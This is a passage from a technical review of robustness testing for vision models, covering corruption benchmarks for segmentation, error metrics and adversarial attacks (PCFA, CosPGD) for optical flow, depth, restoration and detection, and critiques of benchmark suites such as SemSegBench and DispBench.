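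Later studies use much the same corruptions. *Global Average Feature Augmentation for Robust Semantic Segmentation with Transformers* (2024) tests models on corrupted Cityscapes and ADE20K images, and on a second Cityscapes set with dissimilar corruptions. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) covers the same three datasets as Kamann and Rother. On PASCAL VOC, it found some correlation between model size and performance under corruption, but there were too few public models to draw a firm conclusion.

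### Adapting the test to label maps

The original ImageNet-C code is written for 224 × 224 pixel images, so the tester needs a version that accepts other sizes, such as the one Michaelis and colleagues made in 2019 for datasets including Cityscapes. Testing a model on all 75 ImageNet-C corruptions of the 1,449 PASCAL VOC validation images takes about 109,000 forward passes, only roughly 4% of what SEA needs. But the tester has to make several decisions that don't arise when each image has a single label.

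Some corruptions, such as elastic transformation and barrel distortion, move objects. The image's class stays the same, but its pixels no longer line up with the label map. If a bird of 10 × 10 pixels moves two pixels sideways, a perfect prediction overlaps the old label on 80 pixels out of a union of 120, which gives an IoU of only 67%. The tester should therefore warp the labels in the same way or leave the corruption out. Kamann and Rother warped the labels and gave each new pixel the label of its nearest neighbour. Averaging the labels would be wrong because class numbers are arbitrary, and the average of classes 3 and 7 is an unrelated class 5.

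Kamann and Rother's results for barrel distortion look odd. All six DeepLabv3+ models kept at least 90% of their ordinary mIoU, while all six networks outside that family kept between 53% and 57%. Kamann and Rother attribute the difference to the models. Such a uniform loss across six different designs might instead come from how the test handled images or labels for those six networks, although this is only a guess.

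The same severity level can also degrade images by different amounts on different datasets. A blur that spreads each point over 10 pixels covers about a twentieth of the width of a 224-pixel ImageNet image, but only a two-hundredth of the width of a Cityscapes image. Noise, by contrast, can be more severe on Cityscapes. Kamann and Rother measured a signal-to-noise ratio of 13.2 for Cityscapes images with Gaussian noise at severity 1, close to the 12.4 for PASCAL VOC images at severity 3. This is probably because the street scenes are darker, so the same noise is larger relative to the signal. Published scores should be accompanied by the image size, and testers shouldn't compare severities across datasets.

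AlexNet can't serve as the reference because it doesn't produce label maps. Kamann and Rother use DeepLabv3+ with MobileNet-V2 and replace the classification error with 1 − mIoU:

$$\text{CD}_c = \frac{\sum_s \big(1-\text{mIoU}_{s,c}\big)}{\sum_s \big(1-\text{mIoU}^{\text{ref}}_{s,c}\big)}.$$

They call this the corruption degradation. For Xception-71 under Gaussian noise, it is 85.1/93.6, or 91%.

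Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any model can serve as the reference, but the choice can change the ranking. Suppose model A has errors of 40% and 80% on two corruptions, and model B has 50% and 68%. Each error is divided by the reference model's error on the same corruption, and the results are averaged. If the reference has errors of 50% and 90%, A scores 84% and B scores 88%, so A looks more robust. If the reference has errors of 80% on both, A scores 75% and B scores 74%, so B looks more robust.

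Another drawback is that the mIoU error can be high even without corruption. On unaltered ADE20K images, Kamann and Rother's weakest model has 33.1% mIoU and their best has 42.5%. The ratio of the best model's error to the weakest's is already 57.5/66.9, or 86%, so a degradation of 86% on this dataset may reflect only better segmentation of unaltered images. The plain mIoU for each corruption, reported next to the unaltered score, is easier to interpret and needs no reference model.

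### Real bad weather

The Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences (ACDC) contains real street scenes in fog, rain and snow and at night, with label maps. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) took models trained only on ordinary Cityscapes images and compared their scores on ACDC with their scores on artificially corrupted Cityscapes images. They corrupted the images at severity 3 because earlier work had found severity 1 too weak and severity 5 too strong.

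| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Each model's worst score over the 15 corruptions predicted its ACDC score slightly better than its average score did. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing models, though not for every kind of weather.

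That conclusion is too strong for a correlation of 0.759, which leaves over 40% of the variation in ACDC scores unexplained. Newer models also tend to be better at everything, which alone would produce a correlation. The paper's main analysis lacks an obvious control, which is to check how well ordinary Cityscapes scores predict the same ACDC scores. If they do so as well as the scores on corrupted images, the corruptions add nothing. The weak result for night is unsurprising, since the standard brightness corruption makes pictures lighter.

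A network that scores higher on ordinary images can score lower in adverse conditions. *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists ACDC results for two networks trained on Cityscapes. HRNet scores higher than SegFormer on Cityscapes (70.5% mIoU to 67.9%) but has a lower average on ACDC (41.5% to 47.0%).

They also found that training on artificial corruptions improved average scores in real weather only slightly. Adding blur, fog and impulse noise to the training images raised HRNet's ACDC average from 41.5% to 43.2%. Its score rose by 6.6 points in rain but fell by 5.9 in snow. SegFormer gained 2.2 points on average. By comparison, supervised training for the ACDC conditions gives HRNet 65.9%.

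### Edited photographs

Yin and colleagues also built two test sets, Pascal-EA and COCO-EA, by editing photographs with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. They change an object's colour or material, or the whole picture's weather or style, while keeping the outlines so that the old label map still fits. For changes of size and position, they move the labels along with the object. As a control, they passed the photographs through the generator without an edit. These are the average mIoU scores (in %) of 13 models:

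| Test set | Original | No edit | Colour | Material | Weather | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal-EA | 84.4 | 83.2 | 80.5 | 60.0 | 79.6 | 76.2 |
| COCO-EA | 44.6 | 43.9 | 41.9 | 39.2 | 37.5 | 35.6 |

The generator itself lowers scores by about a point. Yin and colleagues conclude that models are most vulnerable to changes of material, such as a bus made of wood. This is true on Pascal-EA, but on COCO-EA, changes of weather and style lower scores more.

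Noise, blur and weather corruptions don't cover changes like these, and training on them can make a model worse at recognising objects with an unusual surface. Yin and colleagues trained Mask2Former, a recent segmentation network, with added blur, fog and impulse noise. Its mIoU on Pascal-EA rose from 85.3% to 86.2% for weather edits but fell from 61.5% to 55.6% for material edits. Training with AugMix had a similar effect.

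Yin and colleagues' summary score exaggerates the harm, however, because it divides the average score on the edited sets by the score on unedited pictures. For AugMix, the summary score falls from 0.89 to 0.84, mostly because the score on unedited pictures improves. The average on the edited sets hardly changes (77.8% before, 77.5% after).

Yin and colleagues also filter the edited images, ignoring pixels where another segmentation model's loss is more than twice, or less than half, the usual loss for that class. This removes bad edits, but it can also remove failures that the benchmark should count. Their method is weakest for night scenes, which they attribute to diffusion models' difficulty with changing light. Artificial corruptions also work poorly for night driving, so real photographs are hardest to replace there.

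### Corruption scores and adversarial robustness

A good corruption score doesn't imply adversarial robustness. Ordinary DeepLabv3+ models keep most of their mIoU under defocus blur, but an ordinary DeepLabv3 falls to 0% accuracy under attack at a radius of 8/255.

Adversarial robustness is an unreliable predictor of corruption robustness. Adversarially trained classifiers do better than ordinary ones on corrupted CIFAR-10 images on average, but Croce and colleagues show that they do worse on images with heavy fog. On 1,000 images with the heaviest fog, an ordinary classifier had 74.4% accuracy, while three adversarially trained ones had between 22.0% and 38.8%.

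A defence that fails against adversarial attacks can still help with ordinary disturbances. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested adversarial logit pairing, a defence other researchers had already broken, on short image sequences with small changes such as a slight tilt or added noise. With the defence, the predicted class changed between frames 41% less often.

These results come from classifiers, and Kamann and Rother tested only segmentation models trained on clean images. Testing the PIR-AT models and ordinary models of the same design on corrupted PASCAL VOC images would show whether adversarial training has the same mixed effect on segmentation. Results for fog should be reported separately, since an average over all corruptions could hide a large loss.

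## Testing depth, optical flow and object detection models

A segmentation model gives each pixel a label that is either right or wrong. Depth and optical-flow models output numbers, which are almost never exactly right even without an attack. A flow model might predict that a point moves 10.3 pixels to the right when it really moves 10. To report what share of pixels an attack has damaged, the tester first has to decide how large an error counts as damage.

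### Measuring errors in numbers

The usual measure for optical flow is the endpoint error, the distance between the predicted motion $f_i$ of pixel i and its true motion $f_i^g$. The average over N pixels is

$$\text{AEE} = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \big\|f_i - f_i^g\big\|_2 .$$

Very different attacks can produce the same average. Suppose a model's predictions are all correct before the attack. One attack then shifts every prediction by 3 pixels, and another shifts 3% of the predictions by 100 pixels and leaves the rest alone. The average error is 3 in both cases, but the share of damaged pixels depends on the threshold:

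| Errors count as damage above | Every pixel off by 3 | 3% of pixels off by 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 100% | 3% |
| 5 pixels | 0% | 3% |

The threshold even determines which attack looks worse, so the tester should fix it before testing and also report the average error. KITTI, a widely used dataset of driving scenes, counts a pixel as an outlier if its error exceeds both 3 pixels and 5% of the true motion. In their CosPGD paper, Agnihotri and colleagues write "or" instead of "and" in this rule, which would make an error of 1 pixel on a motion of 10 pixels an outlier. Anyone comparing published outlier shares should check which version the code uses.

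Testing a depth model also requires choosing a unit for the error. Many depth models use two cameras side by side and estimate disparity, which is how far a point shifts between the left and right images. Depth is inversely proportional to disparity. If a disparity of 35 pixels means 10 metres, underestimating it by one pixel gives a depth of 10.3 metres. At 50 metres the disparity is only 7 pixels, and the same error gives 58 metres. An attack on disparity treats these errors as equal, although the second is almost 30 times as large in metres.

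Most of the losses for attacking segmentation models don't apply directly to depth and optical flow. Masked cross-entropy depends on which pixels are wrong, the Jensen-Shannon and Tsallis losses require a probability for the correct class, and DLR requires a ranking of class scores. Attackers instead maximise the error itself. The endpoint error avoids the main fault of cross-entropy because its gradient with respect to a prediction has length 1 however wrong the prediction is. The squared error has the fault again, since a pixel that is off by 100 has 100 times the influence of a pixel that is off by 1.

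The error measured under an attack is a lower bound on the worst-case error, since a stronger attack can only raise it, whereas a classifier's measured accuracy is an upper bound on its worst-case accuracy.

### The true answer or the model's own answer

Schmalfuss, Scholze and Bruhn (2022), in *A Perturbation-Constrained Adversarial Attack for Evaluating the Robustness of Optical Flow*, measure robustness as the average distance between the flow a model predicts under attack and the flow it predicts for the unaltered frames. They argue that comparing with the true flow instead would mix robustness with accuracy, and that altered frames may have a different true flow, which nobody knows. The second argument is weak for small perturbations, since changing colours by one or two steps out of 255 doesn't change how the cars in the picture move.

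The two measures can disagree. Suppose a point moves 10 pixels, the model predicts 14, and the attack changes the prediction to 10. The error relative to the true motion falls from 4 pixels to 0, even though the prediction has changed by 4 pixels from the model's original output. A model that always predicts no motion would be perfectly robust by the second measure, so Schmalfuss and colleagues want researchers to report accuracy alongside it.

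An attack that uses the model's own output as its reference doesn't need the true flow, which datasets such as KITTI don't publish for their test images. If the attack is untargeted, it needs a random starting point, because the distance from the clean output is zero on the unaltered frames. The loss is then at its minimum, and its gradient gives the attack no direction.

Schmalfuss and colleagues found that accurate networks were the least robust. Their attack moved the predictions of RAFT and GMA, the two most accurate of the five networks, by a large distance. It had the smallest effect on SpyNet, the least accurate. Part of this gap comes from measuring robustness by how far the predictions move. The attack pushes the flow towards zero everywhere, so a fully successful attack moves each prediction by its own length. RAFT predicts an average motion of about 32 pixels on KITTI, while the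 distances that Agnihotri and colleagues report for SpyNet imply an average of at most 14.4 pixels. A perfect attack would therefore move RAFT's predictions more than twice as far as SpyNet's.

Dividing by the length of the original flow makes the comparison fairer. In one test with separate perturbations for each pair of frames, RAFT kept 12% of its average motion and SpyNet kept nearly a third. SpyNet still does better, but by a smaller margin than in the raw distances.

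*Towards Dependable Optical Flow* (2024) scores 33 variants of 17 flow methods under corruptions and reports the change in output and the loss of accuracy separately. Testers can also report both under attack, rather than choosing one, wherever the true flow is available, since both scores come from the same predictions.

### Attacks on optical flow

The attack of Schmalfuss and colleagues is called PCFA, for perturbation-constrained flow attack. The attacker chooses a target flow $f^t$ and searches for changes to both frames that bring the predicted flow $\check f$ as close to it as possible:

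$$\min_{\delta_t,\,\delta_{t+1}} \text{AEE}(\check f, f^t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|(\delta_t,\delta_{t+1})\|_2 \le \varepsilon_2\sqrt{2IC}.$$

Here I is the number of pixels per frame and C is the number of colour channels. The square root makes $\varepsilon_2$ independent of image size, so $\varepsilon_2$ limits the root mean square of all the changes. At $\varepsilon_2 = 0.005$, this limit is 1.3 of the 255 colour steps, though individual values may change by much more.

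PCFA adds a penalty to the loss when the perturbation is too long, rather than using a projection step. To keep each colour value between 0 and 1, it writes the value as ½(tanh w + 1) and optimises w. It runs 20 steps of L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. The penalty doesn't enforce the length limit exactly, so a tester should check the length of the final perturbation.

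The choice of loss again matters a lot. On RAFT at $\varepsilon_2 = 0.005$, with zero flow as the target, attacks using the endpoint error brought the prediction to an average of 3.5 pixels from the target, and those using the squared error brought it to 7.5. Attacks using cosine similarity, as earlier flow attacks had, did nothing and left the prediction 32.4 pixels away, because cosine similarity compares only directions and a zero vector has no direction.

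PCFA also beat I-FGSM, an older attack, on all five networks at every perturbation size, but the comparison favours PCFA. I-FGSM took ten steps, just enough to reach its perturbation limit, and that limit was set in the ℓ∞ norm, while the comparison measured perturbations in the ℓ2 norm.

CosPGD instead keeps PGD but weights the pixels. In a targeted attack, a pixel's weight shrinks as its prediction approaches the target. Agnihotri and colleagues attacked RAFT on KITTI at about 8/255, again with zero flow as the target. The table gives the average distance from the target in pixels, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

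| Iterations | PGD | CosPGD |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14.4 | 14.3 |
| 10 | 10.5 | 9.0 |
| 20 | 8.1 | 6.5 |
| 40 | 7.3 | 4.8 |

The weights clearly helped, but neither attack seems to have come close to the best perturbation. PCFA got within 3.5 pixels with a typical change of 1.3 colour steps, while these attacks could move every value by 8. The comparison isn't exact, because the images came from different parts of KITTI and an ℓ2 attacker may move a few values by more than 8 steps. But the budgets differ so much that the optimiser probably matters more here than the weights.

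Agnihotri and colleagues also compared CosPGD with PCFA under an ℓ2 limit and found them about equally strong. Both attacks aimed for zero flow, but on RAFT they ended about 29 pixels away from it, which is hardly any damage. Schmalfuss and colleagues report a similar distance, 28.9 pixels, for a single universal perturbation applied to all images. Agnihotri and colleagues say they made a separate perturbation for each image, but PCFA should then have come much closer to zero flow. The result is therefore poor evidence that the two attacks are equally strong.

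A more basic problem with flow is that the published CosPGD weight applies a softmax to each pixel's output before comparing it with the target. For a flow vector (u, v), the softmax depends only on u − v, so a prediction of (50, 50) matches a target of (0, 0) and gets a weight of zero, although it is 71 pixels off. For disparity, each pixel has one number, and the softmax of one number is always 1. Applying the published formula literally then turns untargeted CosPGD into ordinary PGD and makes the targeted version multiply the whole loss by zero. A weight based on the endpoint error would avoid these problems.

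In untargeted attacks on RAFT, PGD and CosPGD caused similar average errors, but CosPGD produced fewer outliers, which are pixels with an error above 3 pixels. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that CosPGD spreads moderate errors over many pixels while PGD causes huge errors in a few. That follows only if the average error is small. With an average of 30 pixels, errors below the outlier threshold contribute almost nothing, so fewer outliers would mean larger ones, and CosPGD's errors would be concentrated in fewer pixels than PGD's. The paper's error maps for four images fit the authors' explanation better than the outlier share does.

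Transfer attacks can help detect masked gradients in flow networks too. Schmalfuss and colleagues made universal perturbations for each network and tried them on the others. SpyNet's perturbation shifted RAFT's output by 1.9 pixels on average, less than the 3.5 pixels from RAFT's own, so this comparison gives no sign of masking in RAFT.

### Attacks on image restoration

Restoration models turn a blurred or noisy picture into a clean one, so they output three colour values per pixel. The usual score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which for colours between 0 and 1 is

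$$\text{PSNR} = 10\,\log_{10}\frac{1}{\text{MSE}},$$

where MSE is the mean squared error. A PSNR of 32.9 decibels means a typical error of about 6 of the 255 colour steps, and 5.8 means about 131. Agnihotri and colleagues attacked several deblurring networks, among them NAFNet and a simpler "Baseline" network by the same developers (PSNR in decibels, lower means more damage):

| Network | Unattacked | PGD, 5 iterations | CosPGD, 5 | PGD, 20 | CosPGD, 20 |
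|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restormer | 31.99 | 11.41 | 11.36 | 7.58 | 7.59 |
| Baseline | 32.48 | 10.15 | 10.15 | 7.85 | 7.85 |
| NAFNet | 32.87 | 10.27 | 8.67 | 5.95 | 5.81 |
| Restormer, adversarially trained | 30.25 | 24.50 | 24.49 | 21.58 | 21.58 |
| NAFNet, adversarially trained | 29.91 | 15.76 | 17.33 | 12.73 | 12.30 |

CosPGD has a clear advantage only on the ordinary NAFNet, and that advantage nearly disappears by 20 iterations. On the adversarially trained NAFNet, CosPGD is the weaker attack at first. The softmax probably explains why the two attacks are so often identical, though it doesn't explain the early gap on NAFNet. For colour values between 0 and 1, the weight never falls below 0.67, even if a pure red pixel turns cyan, and a grey pixel that changes to any other shade of grey keeps a weight of 1.

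The adversarially trained Restormer looks fairly robust, but its score was still falling when the test stopped, from 23.5 decibels after 10 PGD iterations to 21.6 after 20. Its training applied a single-step attack to only half of each batch, and attacking half proved too little for segmentation models.

### Object detection

An object detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. An attacker can make the detector miss objects, report objects that aren't there, misplace boxes or assign the wrong classes. The length of the list can change at every step of the attack, so the attacker has no fixed set of decisions to flip, unlike in segmentation, where the model classifies every pixel.

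Most detectors propose many overlapping boxes and then remove duplicates using non-maximum suppression. This step keeps the box with the highest score, discards other boxes of the same class that overlap it too much, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. Because it either keeps or discards each box, it has no useful gradient. An attacker can get around this by maximising the detector's training loss, which depends on the boxes before suppression.

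That loss can rise without any effect on the final list. Suppose a detector proposes two overlapping boxes around a pedestrian, with scores of 0.9 and 0.8, and suppression discards the second. If the attack lowers the first score to 0.3, the loss goes up, but now the second box survives and the detector still finds the pedestrian. The attack has to suppress every good proposal at once. (Detectors of the DETR family learn to give one box per object and don't need this step.)

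Average precision, the usual metric, makes attacks hard to combine, as pooled mIoU does. To compute it for one class, the tester ranks the detections from all test images by score and checks how precision changes as the detector finds more of the true objects. Suppose two photographs show one pedestrian each, and the detector finds them with scores of 0.9 and 0.6. Average precision is 100%. An attack on the second photograph then adds a false pedestrian with a score of 0.85. The false box ranks second, and average precision falls to 83%. If the first pedestrian had scored 0.8, the false box would rank first, and average precision would fall to 67% under the usual rule, which assigns each level of recall the best precision at that level or higher.

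The damage from attacking one photograph thus depends on the detection scores in other photographs. A tester could still search greedily for the worst combination of attacks, as with mIoU, but would have to store every detection with its score instead of a few pixel counts per class.

The largest robustness test for detectors is DetecBench, one of the two benchmarks in *SemSegBench & DetecBench*. It covers 61 detectors and uses only two attacks, PGD and BIM, which is PGD without the random start. The Mannheim team behind it left out attacks made for detectors, such as DAG, because they are difficult to adapt to every architecture. The team acknowledges that general attacks may miss weaknesses specific to detection. In DetecBench's main results, on the COCO dataset, accuracy on unaltered images was at best weakly related to accuracy under attack. The team didn't have enough computing power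 to attack Co-DETR, one of the two best detectors on unaltered and corrupted images.

### What the benchmark suites test

Several suites from 2024 and 2025 aim to do for these tasks what RobustBench did for classifiers. *DispBench* (Agnihotri, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) covers disparity, and *RobustSpring* (2025) covers optical flow, stereo and scene flow (motion in three dimensions).

| Suite | Models or data | Attacks | Attack settings | Reported result |
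|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemSegBench | 76 segmentation models | PGD, SegPGD, CosPGD | 20 iterations, ℓ∞ radius 8/255, also ℓ2 | Lowest mIoU of the attacks |
| DetecBench | 61 detectors | BIM, PGD | 20 iterations | Lower average precision of the two |
| DispBench | 4 disparity models | FGSM, BIM, PGD, APGD, CosPGD | Chosen by the user | Each attack separately |
| RobustSpring | 20,000 corrupted images | None, 20 corruptions | – | Its own corruption score |
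| KITTI-FC and GoPro-FC | 17 flow methods | None, corruptions | – | Output change and accuracy loss |

The last row gives the datasets from *Towards Dependable Optical Flow*. FlowBench is DispBench's sister project for optical flow. Researchers still cite it, for example in *On the Real-World Generalisability of Optical Flow Models* (2026). DispBench's documentation of its attacks largely follows FlowBench's. None of these suites covers depth estimation from a single image.

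DispBench's main results are about image corruptions. On synthetic scenes, noise raised the average disparity error from under 10 pixels to as much as 100, and two newer transformer networks did worse in snow, frost and fog than two older convolutional ones. Agnihotri and colleagues found no correlation between errors on corrupted synthetic scenes and on corrupted KITTI photographs, and conclude that driving simulators can't replace real images in such tests. That conclusion is far too strong, because only two of the four networks had a version for KITTI.

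None of the suites meets the standard that AutoAttack set. SemSegBench and DetecBench come closest. They fix the number of iterations, and their team ran all 6,139 evaluations itself instead of copying developers' claims. But their attacks are all variants of PGD, with no counterpart to Square Attack. They also choose the worst attack for the whole dataset, whereas AutoAttack and SEA choose the worst for each image. DispBench includes Auto-PGD, but users set the parameters, so two papers can report DispBench results from different tests.

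SemSegBench's settings are poorly suited to testing both ordinary and more robust models. At 8/255, almost every ordinary model fails completely, so the scores can't separate them, as SemSegBench notes. For models that don't fail completely, 20 iterations are too few, given that SEA kept improving up to 300 iterations on the tiny PIR-AT model.

The team defends the short attacks by saying it wants to compare models, not measure their absolute robustness. But a weak attack can also rank models incorrectly. NAFNet looked slightly more robust than the Baseline network after five PGD iterations (10.27 decibels against 10.15), but was clearly less robust after 20 (5.95 against 7.85).
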